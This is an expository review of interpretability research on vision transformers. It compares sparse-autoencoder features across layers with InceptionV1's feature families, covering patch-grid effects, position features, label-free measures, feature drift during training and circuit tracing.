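They say early layers represent colours and simple textures, middle layers represent objects, and deeper layers represent whole scenes and events. They also say this agrees with the PatchSAE work, which has the same first author. But the bridge example had no scene stage, so the agreement covers only the move from simple patterns to objects. Neither project counted features by type, so readers can't tell how typical the displayed examples are.

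### How deep are the changes?

The projects used networks with 12 and 24 layers, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable. The fraction of layers a token has passed through is a better measure. Layer 5 in the Yonsei numbering, which starts at 0, is the sixth of twelve layers, or halfway through the network.

| Source | Layers inspected | Who inspected what | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
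| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | 11 of 12 in each of three models, from 8% to 92% of the depth | The researchers labelled 6,600 features; they and 16 students rated interpretability | Feature types and ratings |
| Lim and colleagues, PatchSAE | 4 of 12, at 17%, 42%, 67% and 92% | The researchers examined 12 features on one patch | Nothing by type |
| Lim and colleagues, *VisualScratchpad* | 6 of 24, from 13% to 96% | The researchers displayed selected examples | Nothing by type |
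| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | 8 of 24, from about 10% to 95% | GPT-4o tested up to 100 features at each of five layers; the developers displayed three per layer | Sorting accuracy, but not types |

In all three projects that describe feature types, simple patterns appear in earlier layers than objects. Only *VisualScratchpad* reports a later stage for scenes, and the Yonsei project could not have detected one with its categories.

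The studies agree less on when objects appear. The Yonsei team's animal-forehead feature is halfway through the supervised ViT, and its features for wheels and graffiti are 83% of the way through. *VisualScratchpad* places objects in the middle layers, but uses layer 18, at 79% depth, for its case studies because the features there correspond particularly well to objects. If they do, the scene stage must either overlap with the object stage or occupy only the last fifth of the network. In the bridge example, the strongest features responded to a triangle at 67% depth and did not represent the bridge until 92%.

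These depths are compatible because they measure different things. A single object feature in a dictionary shows that the network represents some objects by that depth. Object features may become the largest group only in later layers, and the strongest features on a given patch later still. A bridge is also larger than an animal's forehead, so the network may need more layers to recognise it. Together, the examples suggest that some object features exist by the middle of the network and that they are common by about four-fifths of the way through, but they don't show at which layer objects overtake colours and textures.

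None of the four projects inspected the output of the last layer. The Yonsei team and PatchSAE stopped one layer before the end of a 12-layer network, and both ViT-L projects stopped at layer 22. Neurons stopped matching recognisable concepts in InceptionV1's last layer, so it is unclear whether dictionary features in a vision transformer would remain interpretable at the last layer.

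## What do the earliest layers of a vision transformer hold?

Features hand-labelled as colours and lines appear in the early layers of a vision transformer, as they do in InceptionV1. But a ViT takes in an image differently, which affects what its early features can detect.

### One linear map, then a view of the whole image

A ViT-B/16 starts with a linear map that turns each image patch into a token. This is equivalent to 768 filters, each 16 pixels wide, that move 16 pixels at a time, so their windows never overlap. A convolutional network instead starts with small filters whose windows do overlap. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) compares the ViT's filters with those in AlexNet's first layers. Both have oriented, edge-like structure, but the ViT's filters spread over more of their window.

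The attention step comes next and consists of several heads (12 in ViT-B), each of which mixes the tokens with its own set of weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far each head attends by averaging the distance from a patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. A head that puts 70% of its weight on the patch itself and 10% on each of three adjacent patches has an attention distance of 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 pixels. One that spreads its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image has a distance of just under 120. In the lowest layers, they found some heads that attend to most of the image and others that stay close to their own patch. This close-range attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, which run a convolutional network before the transformer, so it may serve the same function as the early layers in convolutional networks.

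*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) averaged attention distances over 5,000 images and found the same mixture of local and global heads in the lowest layers, while every head in the highest layers was global. It also compared the heads of the first layer with the early layers of a ResNet, a convolutional network, using a similarity score that is high when two sets of activations agree on which images resemble each other. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so global heads compute something that an early convolutional layer doesn't.

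Raghu and colleagues also measured effective receptive fields, meaning how strongly each input pixel influences the token at the centre of the image. Early ViT layers had larger fields than early ResNet layers, but the centre patch still dominated because the residual stream carries each patch's own content forward. The centre patch mattered far less in the attention output before it joins the residual stream. Dictionaries trained on the residual stream are therefore likely to find mostly local features in early layers, even though attention is global.

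### Later checks

Vision transformers don't always learn local attention. Raghu and colleagues found it in models trained on about 300 million images, but their two largest models didn't learn it from ImageNet's 1.2 million alone. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) showed that training techniques also matter. They trained a small eight-layer ViT on datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 small images, with and without some common techniques. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attention distance of the most local head fell from 0.316 to 0.008 of the image diagonal with these techniques. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, was responsible. The distance was at most 0.024 in every version with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every version without it.

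Their images are split into an 8 by 8 grid of patches, so 0.008 of the diagonal is 0.08 patch widths. Any other patch is at least one width away, so this head must put at least 92% of its weight on the patch itself. It is local in the sense that it hardly mixes patches, unlike a convolutional filter, which combines neighbouring positions.

Two later studies support the 2021 account. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) found that a token's effective receptive field is strongest on its own patch and includes parts of other patches, and that several ViTs with different training have similar fields. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) found that small ViTs have a wide range of attention distances in all but the last few layers.

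These studies measure where information comes from, but not which features result. The main source on the features themselves is still the hand-labelled dictionaries of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. In those dictionaries, early-layer features mostly detect patterns within a single patch, as the receptive fields would suggest.

### A corner on the patch grid

The clearest example is the L-shaped corner detector in layer 0 of the supervised ViT (feature 5), which misses corners that the patch grid splits. A simplified case shows why. Suppose patches are 4 pixels wide instead of 16, and an image has four of them. A corner of five dark pixels lies inside the top-left patch:

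```
# . . . | . . . .
# . . . | . . . .
# # # . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
- - - - + - - - -
. . . . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
```

Now move the same corner two pixels to the right and two down:

```
. . . . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
. . # . | . . . .
. . # . | . . . .
- - - - + - - - -
. . # # | # . . .
. . . . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
. . . . | . . . .
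```

Suppose a patch's score for the corner feature is the number of its dark pixels that are also dark in the first drawing, minus the number of its other dark pixels, and the feature is active when the score is above 4.

| Patch | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 |

In the second image, the top-left patch contains a short vertical line, the bottom-left patch a short horizontal line, and the bottom-right patch a dot. None contains a corner, so the feature is inactive everywhere. A convolutional filter with the same weights, moving one pixel at a time, would score 5 at some position in each image.

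The simplified feature also fails, scoring −1, if the corner moves one pixel right or down within its patch. The real network can do better because layer 0 includes an MLP, which could combine several such scores, one for each placement. Attention could also bring the three fragments of a split corner together in one token. Feature 5's behaviour suggests that it doesn't use attention this way. Another feature might detect split corners, but the team doesn't report one.

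The patch grid splits any pattern that doesn't fit inside one patch. A pattern w pixels wide and high, placed at random, fits inside one patch of width P with probability ((P − w + 1) / P)².

| Pattern size | 14-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| 8 pixels | 25% | 32% | 61% |
| 12 pixels | 5% | 10% | 43% |

A grid of 16-pixel patches splits an 8-pixel corner about two times in three. In Zeiler and Fergus's convolutional network, the first-layer filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so at least one window always contains a whole 5-pixel corner.

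### Curves at every angle

The team also tested whether ViTs have curve detectors like InceptionV1's. They drew artificial images with a curve inside each patch, varying its angle and curvature. For each candidate feature, they took the highest activation across all patches and images with the same angle, and plotted it against the angle as a radial tuning curve.

Each curve feature in the second layer of the supervised ViT responds to a specific angle, and together the features cover the full circle. This coverage is closer to that of the dictionary features Gorton found in InceptionV1 than to that of InceptionV1's neurons, which left gaps. The similarity is evidence that the two architectures learn the same family of curve features. The team also reports curve features in layer 3 of CLIP and DINOv2, which appear to be built from line features, but it gives tuning curves only for the supervised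 ViT.

The method tests each feature under the best possible conditions, since every artificial curve sits inside a patch. In a photograph, a curve usually runs through several patches, and a feature that resembles the corner detector would miss some of them. Taking the maximum over all degrees of bending also doesn't show whether a feature responds to gentle curves, tight ones or both. Angular coverage is well supported, but it is unclear whether these features follow a curve across an image as reliably as InceptionV1's neurons do.

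Curves also appear early in vision transformers. InceptionV1 has tiny curves in its third layer and full curve detectors in its fourth, after pooling has widened the receptive field. A ViT's 16-pixel-wide patch is already large enough to contain a short curve. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled only about the lowest quarter of a ViT's.

### Features for a place in the image

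Some early features respond to a location, whatever the image shows there. To find them, the team adapted a test from research on language models, where some neurons respond to a word's position in the text. The test measures the mutual information between a feature's activity and the patch position, or how much knowing the position tells you about whether the feature is active:

I = (1/T) Σ [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

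The sum runs over the T patch positions, f_p is how often the feature is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. The team counted a feature as a position detector if its value of I was above 0.05.

In a ViT-B/16, T is 196. A feature that is always active on one row of 14 patches and nowhere else scores 0.26 (with natural logarithms). Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so an object feature might be active on 10% of patches in the central half of the image and 5% elsewhere. That feature would score 0.005, a tenth of the threshold. The test therefore separates position features from features whose objects tend to be central.

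A feature that is always active at only one position scores 0.032 and fails the threshold test. A single-patch detector can pass only if it is also active on some neighbouring patches, so the test probably misses the most precise detectors. The team says that a range of reasonable thresholds gives similar results.

In early layers, position detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. In deeper layers, their activity is more spread out. The researchers think attention is the likely cause, because it mixes positional information from different tokens.

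Position features arise from the learned position embeddings. The model adds the same vector to the patch at row 3, column 7, for example, in every image. A dictionary has to reconstruct this vector every time, and devoting a feature to it is an efficient way to do so. If the embeddings along a row share a component, one feature can account for it in all 14 patches. A convolutional network adds no such vector and applies the same weights everywhere, and the InceptionV1 catalogue has no position family.

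The network retains information about location as these features become diffuse. When Raghu and colleagues compared the final tokens of a ViT with the input image, each token was most similar to its own patch. Tokens at the edge of the image also resembled other edge patches.

### Other models and other patch sizes

The early layers look similar in all three models that the Yonsei team labelled, although DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches and the other two have 16-pixel patches. Lim and colleagues independently found early-layer features that respond to position and colour in *VisualScratchpad*, which uses a larger CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches, so two groups have found position features in CLIP. Their earlier PatchSAE work found hard-to-read features in layer 2 that also fit the patch-level account, although they didn't identify the patterns.

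*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) supports the same conclusion without using dictionaries. It sorted images by number of edges, warmth of colour and complexity of texture. In the early layers of a ViT, DINOv2, the transformer iGPT and a modern convolutional network, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same low-level category. Colour mattered a great deal in all four models.

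There is less dictionary evidence for DINOv2. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied only its CLS token, which holds no information in early layers, so its results aren't evidence for or against the early patch features. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for every layer of CLIP and of DINO, an earlier self-supervised model. They evaluated reconstruction and sparsity but didn't sort the features by type.

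Features for colour, lines and position therefore appear with both 16-pixel and 14-pixel patches. But these sizes are close, and the model with smaller patches often differs in size or training too. A larger difference in patch size could matter more. Joseph and colleagues needed 500 or more active features per patch for a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, perhaps because a larger patch contains more to describe. They say the link between patch size and the number of active features needs further study.

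At the other extreme, a patch can be a single pixel, which has a colour but no edge, curve or corner for the first linear map to detect. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) compared such a model with one that uses 2-pixel patches. In its early layers, the single-pixel model attends more to small groups of nearby pixels, as one would expect if attention has to assemble the patterns that the linear map detects in larger patches. Its early attention also picks out the foreground object, so early layers with global attention can do more than combine neighbours. No one appears to have compared dictionaries on models that differ only in patch size, so it is unclear whether corner and curve features would appear at the same depth in each.

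### Which InceptionV1 families have turned up?

The Yonsei team ran dedicated tests only for curves and positions. For other families, the evidence is a hand label or a single example.

| InceptionV1 family | Evidence in vision transformers |
|---|---|
| Edges and lines | Line features in all three models |
| Colour and colour contrast | Features for single colours and for abrupt changes of colour |
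| Curves | Tuning curves in the supervised ViT, named features in CLIP and DINOv2 |
| Corners | A feature for corners that fit inside a patch |
| Textures and fur | Several features, including a fur texture in layer 1 |
| Circles and eyes | Round shapes, and an animal-eye feature in layer 4 of DINOv2 |
| Edges regardless of which side is darker | No reported test |
| Absence of colour | No reported test, although one layer 1 feature responds to a greyish tone |
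| Fine detail on one side, smooth texture on the other | No reported test |
| Object boundaries that combine several cues | No reported test |

The position features and the corner detector's dependence on a fixed grid are new. Some early features are also surprisingly specific. Layer 2 of the supervised ViT has one for cat whiskers, and the model begins to recognise letters and numerals at layer 3. These are individual examples, so they don't contradict the general progression, but they show that early features aren't always low-level.

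The untested families may still exist in vision transformers. The team reports features for smooth textures, but InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to the contrast between a smooth side and a detailed one. Researchers could test for these as they did for curves, using artificial images that place the two textures side by side at every angle. Varying the border's position would also help, because a border that runs between two patches leaves each patch with only one texture, and a feature could detect the contrast only if attention had combined information from both patches.

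## Do measures that need no human labeller show the same order?

Hand labels can reflect what the annotators expect to find at each depth. Several studies avoid this problem by scoring features with a formula. Most of the formulas use ImageNet's class labels, which people assigned to the photographs years before anyone trained the dictionaries, so expectations about a particular layer can't affect the scores. But most of these scores measure how features relate to object classes, and none directly measures whether a feature responds to an edge or a colour.

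### Features and the ImageNet category tree

ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with "Pembroke corgi" below "corgi" and "corgi" below "dog". A feature that is active on every kind of whale and on nothing else matches one branch of this tree. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* measures how often such matches occur in a DINOv2 model with 40 layers. The researchers trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on the CLS token at each layer and ran ImageNet's validation photographs through each dictionary.

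For each feature, they list the classes on which it is active and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains all of those classes. Then

coverage = (classes on which the feature is active) / (all ImageNet classes on that branch)

They also compute a feature's height, the average number of steps in the tree from the feature's classes up to the top of the branch. A feature for animals has a larger height than a feature for corgis.

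Feature 657 in layer 24, for example, is active on seven bird species and has a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the bird branch has 59 classes (7 / 59 = 0.119). A feature active on all 59 would score 1. If that feature were also active on teapots, the smallest branch containing both birds and teapots would include nearly all of ImageNet, and coverage would fall to about 60 / 1,000, or 0.06. One stray class can therefore give an otherwise excellent bird feature a low score. Coverage can also be misleadingly high, because a feature active on a single class always scores 1, as does a feature active on all 1,000. The researchers therefore read coverage together with height.

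At layer 24, 60% of the way through the network, most features are active either on a single class or on many unrelated ones, though the bird feature is an exception. The number of features with high coverage grows through layers 28, 32 and 36. Layer 36 has 90 features (0.7% of its dictionary) that are active on several classes and have a coverage of exactly 1, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The researchers state in their discussion that early layers align more strongly with the tree, but their results show the opposite.

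A few matches could arise by chance, so *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compared the features from all 40 dictionaries with the same number of random directions and with the model's own neurons.

| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
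| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

Dictionary features match a branch almost perfectly about 80 times as often as random directions do, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, only about one feature in a thousand matches this well. The table pools all the layers, which average 12 such features each. Layer 36 has at least 90, which is consistent with the rise in the later layers.

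DINOv2 was trained without labels, so any match with the tree must come from the images. However, members of a branch often look alike, so a feature for woodwind instruments may respond to a long thin tube near a person's face. Coverage would be the same whether the feature captured that shape or the category.

The measure is also poor at identifying low-level features. A feature for the colour green would have low coverage because it would be active on frogs, golf balls on grass and many other classes. A feature for grass, or a polysemantic feature with no clear meaning, would also have low coverage. The many features at layer 24 that are active on unrelated classes could be any of these. The early layers don't help tell them apart, because this model's CLS token contains almost no information about the image there.

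### Features and labelled regions

Class labels describe a whole photograph, so they are a crude test of what a feature detects on one patch. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labels for regions instead. They trained dictionaries on the patch tokens of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with hand-outlined objects such as people and toilets. For each feature and each type of object, they fitted a classifier that uses only that feature's activation to predict whether a patch shows the object.

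With the best type of dictionary, 58% of the object types had a feature that predicted them reasonably well (an average precision of at least 0.3). The researchers picked the layer with the lowest classifier error on the training images. For their basic L1 dictionary, this was the last of the model's 24 layers.

The last layer did worse on butterflies. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small markings, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. Beattie and colleagues trained dictionaries on layers 22 and 24 and scored how well each feature separated two lookalike subspecies. The score depends on how often a random image of one subspecies activates the feature more than a random image of the other. If this happens 90% of the time, the score is 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8,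 and a feature that doesn't separate them at all scores 0.

Layer 22 scored higher on all three pairs of lookalikes. The comparison involves only two layers, but it suggests that the best layer depends on what the labels describe. The last layer matched whole objects best, while small markings on a wing were easier to separate two layers earlier. A measure based on object labels therefore tends to favour late layers, even if earlier layers contain equally clear features that the dataset doesn't label.

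### Do photographs of the same class share features?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes a measure that doesn't need to match individual features to classes. For each photograph, the team works backwards from the score the model gives to the correct class and keeps the 100 features in each layer that contribute most to it. If two photographs of a tabby cat rely on the same features, their two sets will overlap. The Dice score measures this overlap:

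Dice = 2 × (features in both sets) / (size of the first set + size of the second set)

Two random sets would also share a few features, so the team subtracts the score expected by chance, which gives the adjusted Dice score.

Suppose each layer's dictionary has 20 features and the method keeps four per photograph. The features below are invented.

| | Tabby on grass | Tabby on a sofa | Teapot on a sofa |
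|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | green, upright line, fur, grey | red, level line, fur, brown | red, curve, white, shine |
| Late layer | cat's face, stripes, whiskers, lawn | cat's face, stripes, whiskers, sofa | handle, spout, teapot, sofa |

In the early layer, the two tabbies share only "fur", so their Dice score is 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. Two random sets of four features out of 20 have an expected score of 4 / 20 = 0.2, and subtracting this gives an adjusted score of 0.05. In the late layer, the tabbies share three features, so their Dice score is 0.75 and their adjusted score is 0.55. The tabby and the teapot on the sofa share one feature in each layer, "red" in the early layer and "sofa" in the late layer, so their adjusted score stays at 0.05.

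In the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, overlap between photographs of the same class rose in the later layers, while overlap between photographs of different classes stayed low. The paper plots these trends but doesn't give exact values in the text.

Part of this rise may come from how the team selects features. The method starts from the "tabby" score for both tabby photographs, but from a different class score for the teapot. In the last layers, which are closest to the score, it would pick similar features for the two tabbies partly because they share that starting point. One could test this by comparing the 100 most active features in each photograph, regardless of how much they contribute to the class score. If overlap between photographs of the same class still rose with depth, the selection method could not be the reason.

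Even a rise that passed this test would not establish an order from edges to objects, because any process that gradually removes differences between members of a class would also make overlap rise with depth. Suppose a network's early features each responded to one kind of animal seen from one angle, such as a cat from the left. Two photographs of tabbies taken from different angles would share few of these features. If later layers combined the angles, overlap would rise even though the network had no edge features. Telling these processes apart requires knowing what the early features respond to, and so far that information comes from the hand labels and from artificial images of curves.

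### How hard is each layer to reconstruct?

The same team also used a measure that needs neither class labels nor names. From its range of dictionaries for each layer, it estimated the size and sparsity level needed to reach its FVU limit of 0.15. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features per token, which the team takes as a sign that they encode more complex information, but the last two layers it studied needed fewer.

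Dictionaries trained on the 40-layer DINOv2 also became worse at reconstructing the CLS token in later layers, while a simple classifier trained on the same token became more accurate. The CLS token is trivial to reconstruct in the early layers, so this increase in error is less informative. The Yonsei dictionaries also cover patch tokens, so they are better evidence that the activations become more varied with depth.

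Adding object features to the low-level ones could make activations more varied, but so could adding finer textures or more combinations of position and colour. The measure is therefore evidence that the features change with depth, but it does not show in which direction.

### Following features through training

All the measures so far apply to finished models. Järve and colleagues looked at how features change during training. They trained a 12-layer ViT with only 192 neurons per token for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) to classify ImageNet photographs. At each epoch they sampled, they trained a dictionary of 960 features on each layer's CLS token. They could then take a feature from any of these dictionaries and look for it in all the others.

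Different dictionaries may scale their activations differently, so the researchers compare how two features rank the same photographs. Suppose a feature at layer 7 has activations of 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 on five photographs, and a feature at layer 5 has activations of 30, 41, 12, 8 and 3. The numbers are very different, but the rankings differ only in the order of the top two photographs. Spearman's rank correlation gives

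ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

where n is the number of photographs and d is the difference between a photograph's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

For every cell, the researchers calculate this correlation for both the original feature's encoder row and the best match in the cell's own dictionary, and use the higher value as the similarity score.

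To locate a feature at a given epoch, they keep the layers where its score is more than half of its best score elsewhere in the grid. They then find the feature's centre by averaging the layer numbers, giving more weight to higher scores. If a feature scores equally well at layers 6, 7 and 8 early in training, its centre is 7. If it later scores equally well at layers 4 and 5, its centre is 4.5 and it has drifted by −2.5 layers.

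A feature has migrated if it drifts by more than one layer. It is stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and spends at least 70% of its weighted active time within one layer of its main position. Features detectable across many layers count as "spread" and belong to neither group. The cutoff is set so that a feature equally detectable at three of the 12 layers throughout training is still localised, but one equally detectable at four is spread.

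Three results stand out:

- Most migration happens early in training.
- Features move towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones. At most 4% of the features from any one cell migrated deeper. In the parts of the grid with the strongest movement, the average drift was about 2.5 layers towards the input.
- Features in deeper layers become stable first. Those in early layers also become more stable over time, but never to the same extent.

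Early-layer features also tend to last longer during training. Some remain detectable through most of it, though they move between layers. Features found in the middle and deep layers at the start of training tend to disappear quickly.

The definition of location is fairly permissive. The cutoff is relative to each feature's own best score, so a feature whose best match anywhere is only 0.2 still counts as present wherever it scores above 0.1. Some apparent movements may therefore connect features that are only loosely related. The researchers also note that many activations are zero, which creates ties in the rankings, and that they did not repeat the experiment with different random starting points. They studied one small supervised model, although they cite earlier evidence that its activations resemble those of a ViT-Base.

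### Class structure depends on the size of the dictionary

In the same experiment, an automatic rule labelled a feature as class-specific if it was less than half as active on its second-best class as on its best one. The class-specific share of the features examined rose from 8% after one epoch (70 of 825) to 33% after 300 epochs (461 of 1,406), but class-specific features were no more or less likely to migrate than other types.

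The comparison across depth used label entropy, which is low when a feature is active on a single class and high when its activity is spread over many. When the model was trained on Mixed 10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, deeper layers had lower entropy, so their features were more selective for class. On the full ImageNet, deeper layers had higher entropy instead.

The researchers suggest that the dictionary was too small. With 960 features for 1,000 classes, there aren't enough for each class to have its own, so many features have to cover several classes. With ten classes, each can have many features. If this explanation is right, the number of features per class can reverse a depth profile based on class labels. The DINOv2 dictionaries that matched the WordNet tree had about 12 features for each class, so their features had much less need to cover several classes.

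### Does a feature belong to a layer?

Järve and colleagues found that a feature in a vision transformer can be detectable at several layers at once, and that the layer where it is easiest to detect can change during training. Saying that a curve feature is "in layer 2" is therefore only partly right, because it suggests that the feature has a fixed place, like a neuron in InceptionV1.

The residual stream makes the first of these likely, because whatever one layer adds stays in a token's vector unless a later layer cancels it. Järve and colleagues found that features from the first layer became detectable across a wider range of layers during training, and they suggest that residual connections may be the reason. A layer-5 dictionary may therefore contain features that the network computed several layers earlier.

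If a colour feature persists from layer 1 to layer 6, the dictionaries at all six layers may include it, and it would then count towards the hand-labelled share at each layer. The shares therefore show which kinds of feature are present at each depth, but not where the network first computes them. A falling share of colour features could mean that the network removes colour information, or that the information remains while the number of object features grows.

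In a vision transformer, training can change the depth at which a feature is easiest to detect. Järve and colleagues saw features emerge in later layers and then become detectable in earlier ones, so the depth of an object feature in a finished model may partly depend on how long the model trained. In a convolutional network, by contrast, receptive fields limit what a neuron can detect at a given depth, however long the network trains.

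However, an average drift of 2.5 layers is only about a fifth of the depth of a 12-layer network, and the deeper layers settled early. Drift of that size could change whether object features seem to appear halfway through a network or two layers later, but it is too small to reverse an order that runs from the first layers to the last.

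## Does the network build later features from earlier ones?

Simple features tend to appear in earlier layers than complex ones, but this order alone doesn't show that the network builds the complex features from the simple ones. A network could detect green in layer 2 and apples in layer 9 without using the green feature to recognise apples. In a hierarchy, the apple feature would depend on the green feature, so removing the green feature would weaken the apple feature.

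In InceptionV1, researchers could look for later features' dependence on earlier ones in the weights between neurons in adjacent layers. In a vision transformer, no single weight connects two dictionary features, because an attention step and an MLP lie between one layer's residual stream and the next. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* estimates the connections instead.

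### Tracing a prediction backwards

The residual replacement model is a graph whose nodes are the features in each layer's dictionary and whose edges connect features in adjacent layers. Every layer also has an error node for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so the nodes together account for the whole activation. The Yonsei team averages each feature's activation over all tokens, so a feature such as "green" has one node per layer instead of one for each of 197 tokens.

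The importance of the edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the quantity to explain, usually the score of the correct class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. From right to left, the formula multiplies the difference between u and its median by the change in d per unit of u, then by the change in m per unit of d. The result estimates how much resetting u to its median would change m if the effect travelled only through d.

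The team then builds a circuit from the output backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features that matter most to the class score.
2. In the layer before, keep the k features whose edges into the features already kept have the largest total importance.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Suppose k is 1, the circuit already contains a "Granny Smith" feature in layer 9, and each unit of that feature adds 2 to the class score. These numbers are invented.

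| Layer 8 feature | Activation above median | Effect on "Granny Smith" per unit | Importance to "Granny Smith" | Importance to other layer 9 features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round fruit | 4 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Green | 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Lawn | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

"Lawn" has the largest total, but most of it comes from many minor features outside the circuit. Earlier methods for language models rank features by this total, so they would select "lawn". The Yonsei method counts only edges into the circuit and selects "round fruit".

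Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the team also corrects them. One problem comes from normalisation, which divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. The vector as a whole therefore gets an estimated effect of zero, even though the output is computed entirely from it. The correction extends an existing method called LibraGrad and blocks some of the backward paths through normalisation and attention. Treating the spread as a constant, for example, makes the contributions add up to the output.

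### Do the circuits account for the output?

The team's main test is faithfulness, which compares the class score of the circuit C with that of the full model G and of an empty circuit ∅:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The team removed a feature by resetting it to its median activation. For example, if the full model scores 12, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 11, the faithfulness is (11 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 90%. Faithfulness depends on how many features the circuit keeps, so the team measured it at eleven sizes, from no features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve. It used 1,500 images from ImageNet's validation set.

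| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features ranked by total importance | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features ranked by edges into the circuit | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Random circuits score well above zero because the curve includes circuits with half or all of the features. Neuron circuits in CLIP score barely higher than random neurons, which score 25.0%, but feature circuits recover most of the class score in all three models. The 94.1% score covers all circuit sizes, so it is not the score of the team's example circuits, which have three features per layer.

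A circuit is faithful if its features are enough to produce the class score. This could happen with the right features in the last layer and irrelevant ones in every earlier layer, so high faithfulness doesn't show that features in one layer produce those in the next. The team therefore added a measure it calls causality. They removed the circuit's features at one layer and recorded the average proportional fall in its features at later layers. Causality was 54.5% for the supervised ViT, 54.8% for DINOv2 and 53.8% for CLIP, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This is the most direct evidence of dependence between layers across all three models, but it is less impressive than the faithfulness scores. An older algorithm designed for convolutional networks had slightly higher causality in two of the three models, including 57.2% for the supervised ViT, though its faithfulness there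 was only 56.3%.

Another method gives independent evidence of small circuits in vision transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for the connections that a ViT-B and an OpenCLIP model (an open reproduction of CLIP) need to recognise each ImageNet class. Its method, Vi-CD, kept near-perfect accuracy on the ViT-B with fewer than 10% of the connections. Edge attribution patching, a gradient method from language model research, did little better on the ViT-B than removing connections at random, which fits the Yonsei team's experience with uncorrected gradients. These accuracy figures don't show whether the remaining connections run from simple features to complex ones.

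### A Granny Smith, layer by layer

The team's main example is a photograph of a Granny Smith, a green apple that has its own ImageNet class. The circuit keeps three features in each layer of the supervised ViT:

| Layer | What the circuit's features detect |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Green |
| 6 | Round shapes |
| 8 | Round fruits |
| 9 | Granny Smith apples, and nothing else |
| 10 | Granny Smith apples, which dominate the class score |

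The specific feature in layer 9 combines the colour with the shape. One would expect this order in a convolutional network, although the round shape appears late, after more than half of the layers. An apple that fills much of the picture covers many patches, so the network has to combine information from all of them to detect the outline, whereas a single patch can show green.

The other examples vary more. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a street sign, the writing activates features for stripes in layer 0, diagonal lines in layer 1, curves in layer 2, and letters and numerals from layer 3 on. A feature for wide boards appears in layer 8 and one for signboards in layer 9. In DINOv2's circuit for a hare, features in layers 1 to 3 respond to the eye as a texture or a shape, and those in layers 4 and 5 respond to animal eyes. Later features respond to the area around the eye and the snout,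 and one in the last layer responds to the hare's face.

CLIP's circuit for a wall clock has features for the background in layers 0 and 1, digits in layer 6, tick marks in layer 7, a round clock in layer 8 and clocks in general in layers 9 and 10. Layers 6 to 10 look like a hierarchy of parts and wholes. How the background features contribute to a digit is less clear, and the early layers of CLIP's oscilloscope circuit are unclear in the same way. The background may help to separate the object from its surroundings, or it may just predict the class because clocks usually hang on plain walls. The importance scores don't show which explanation is right.

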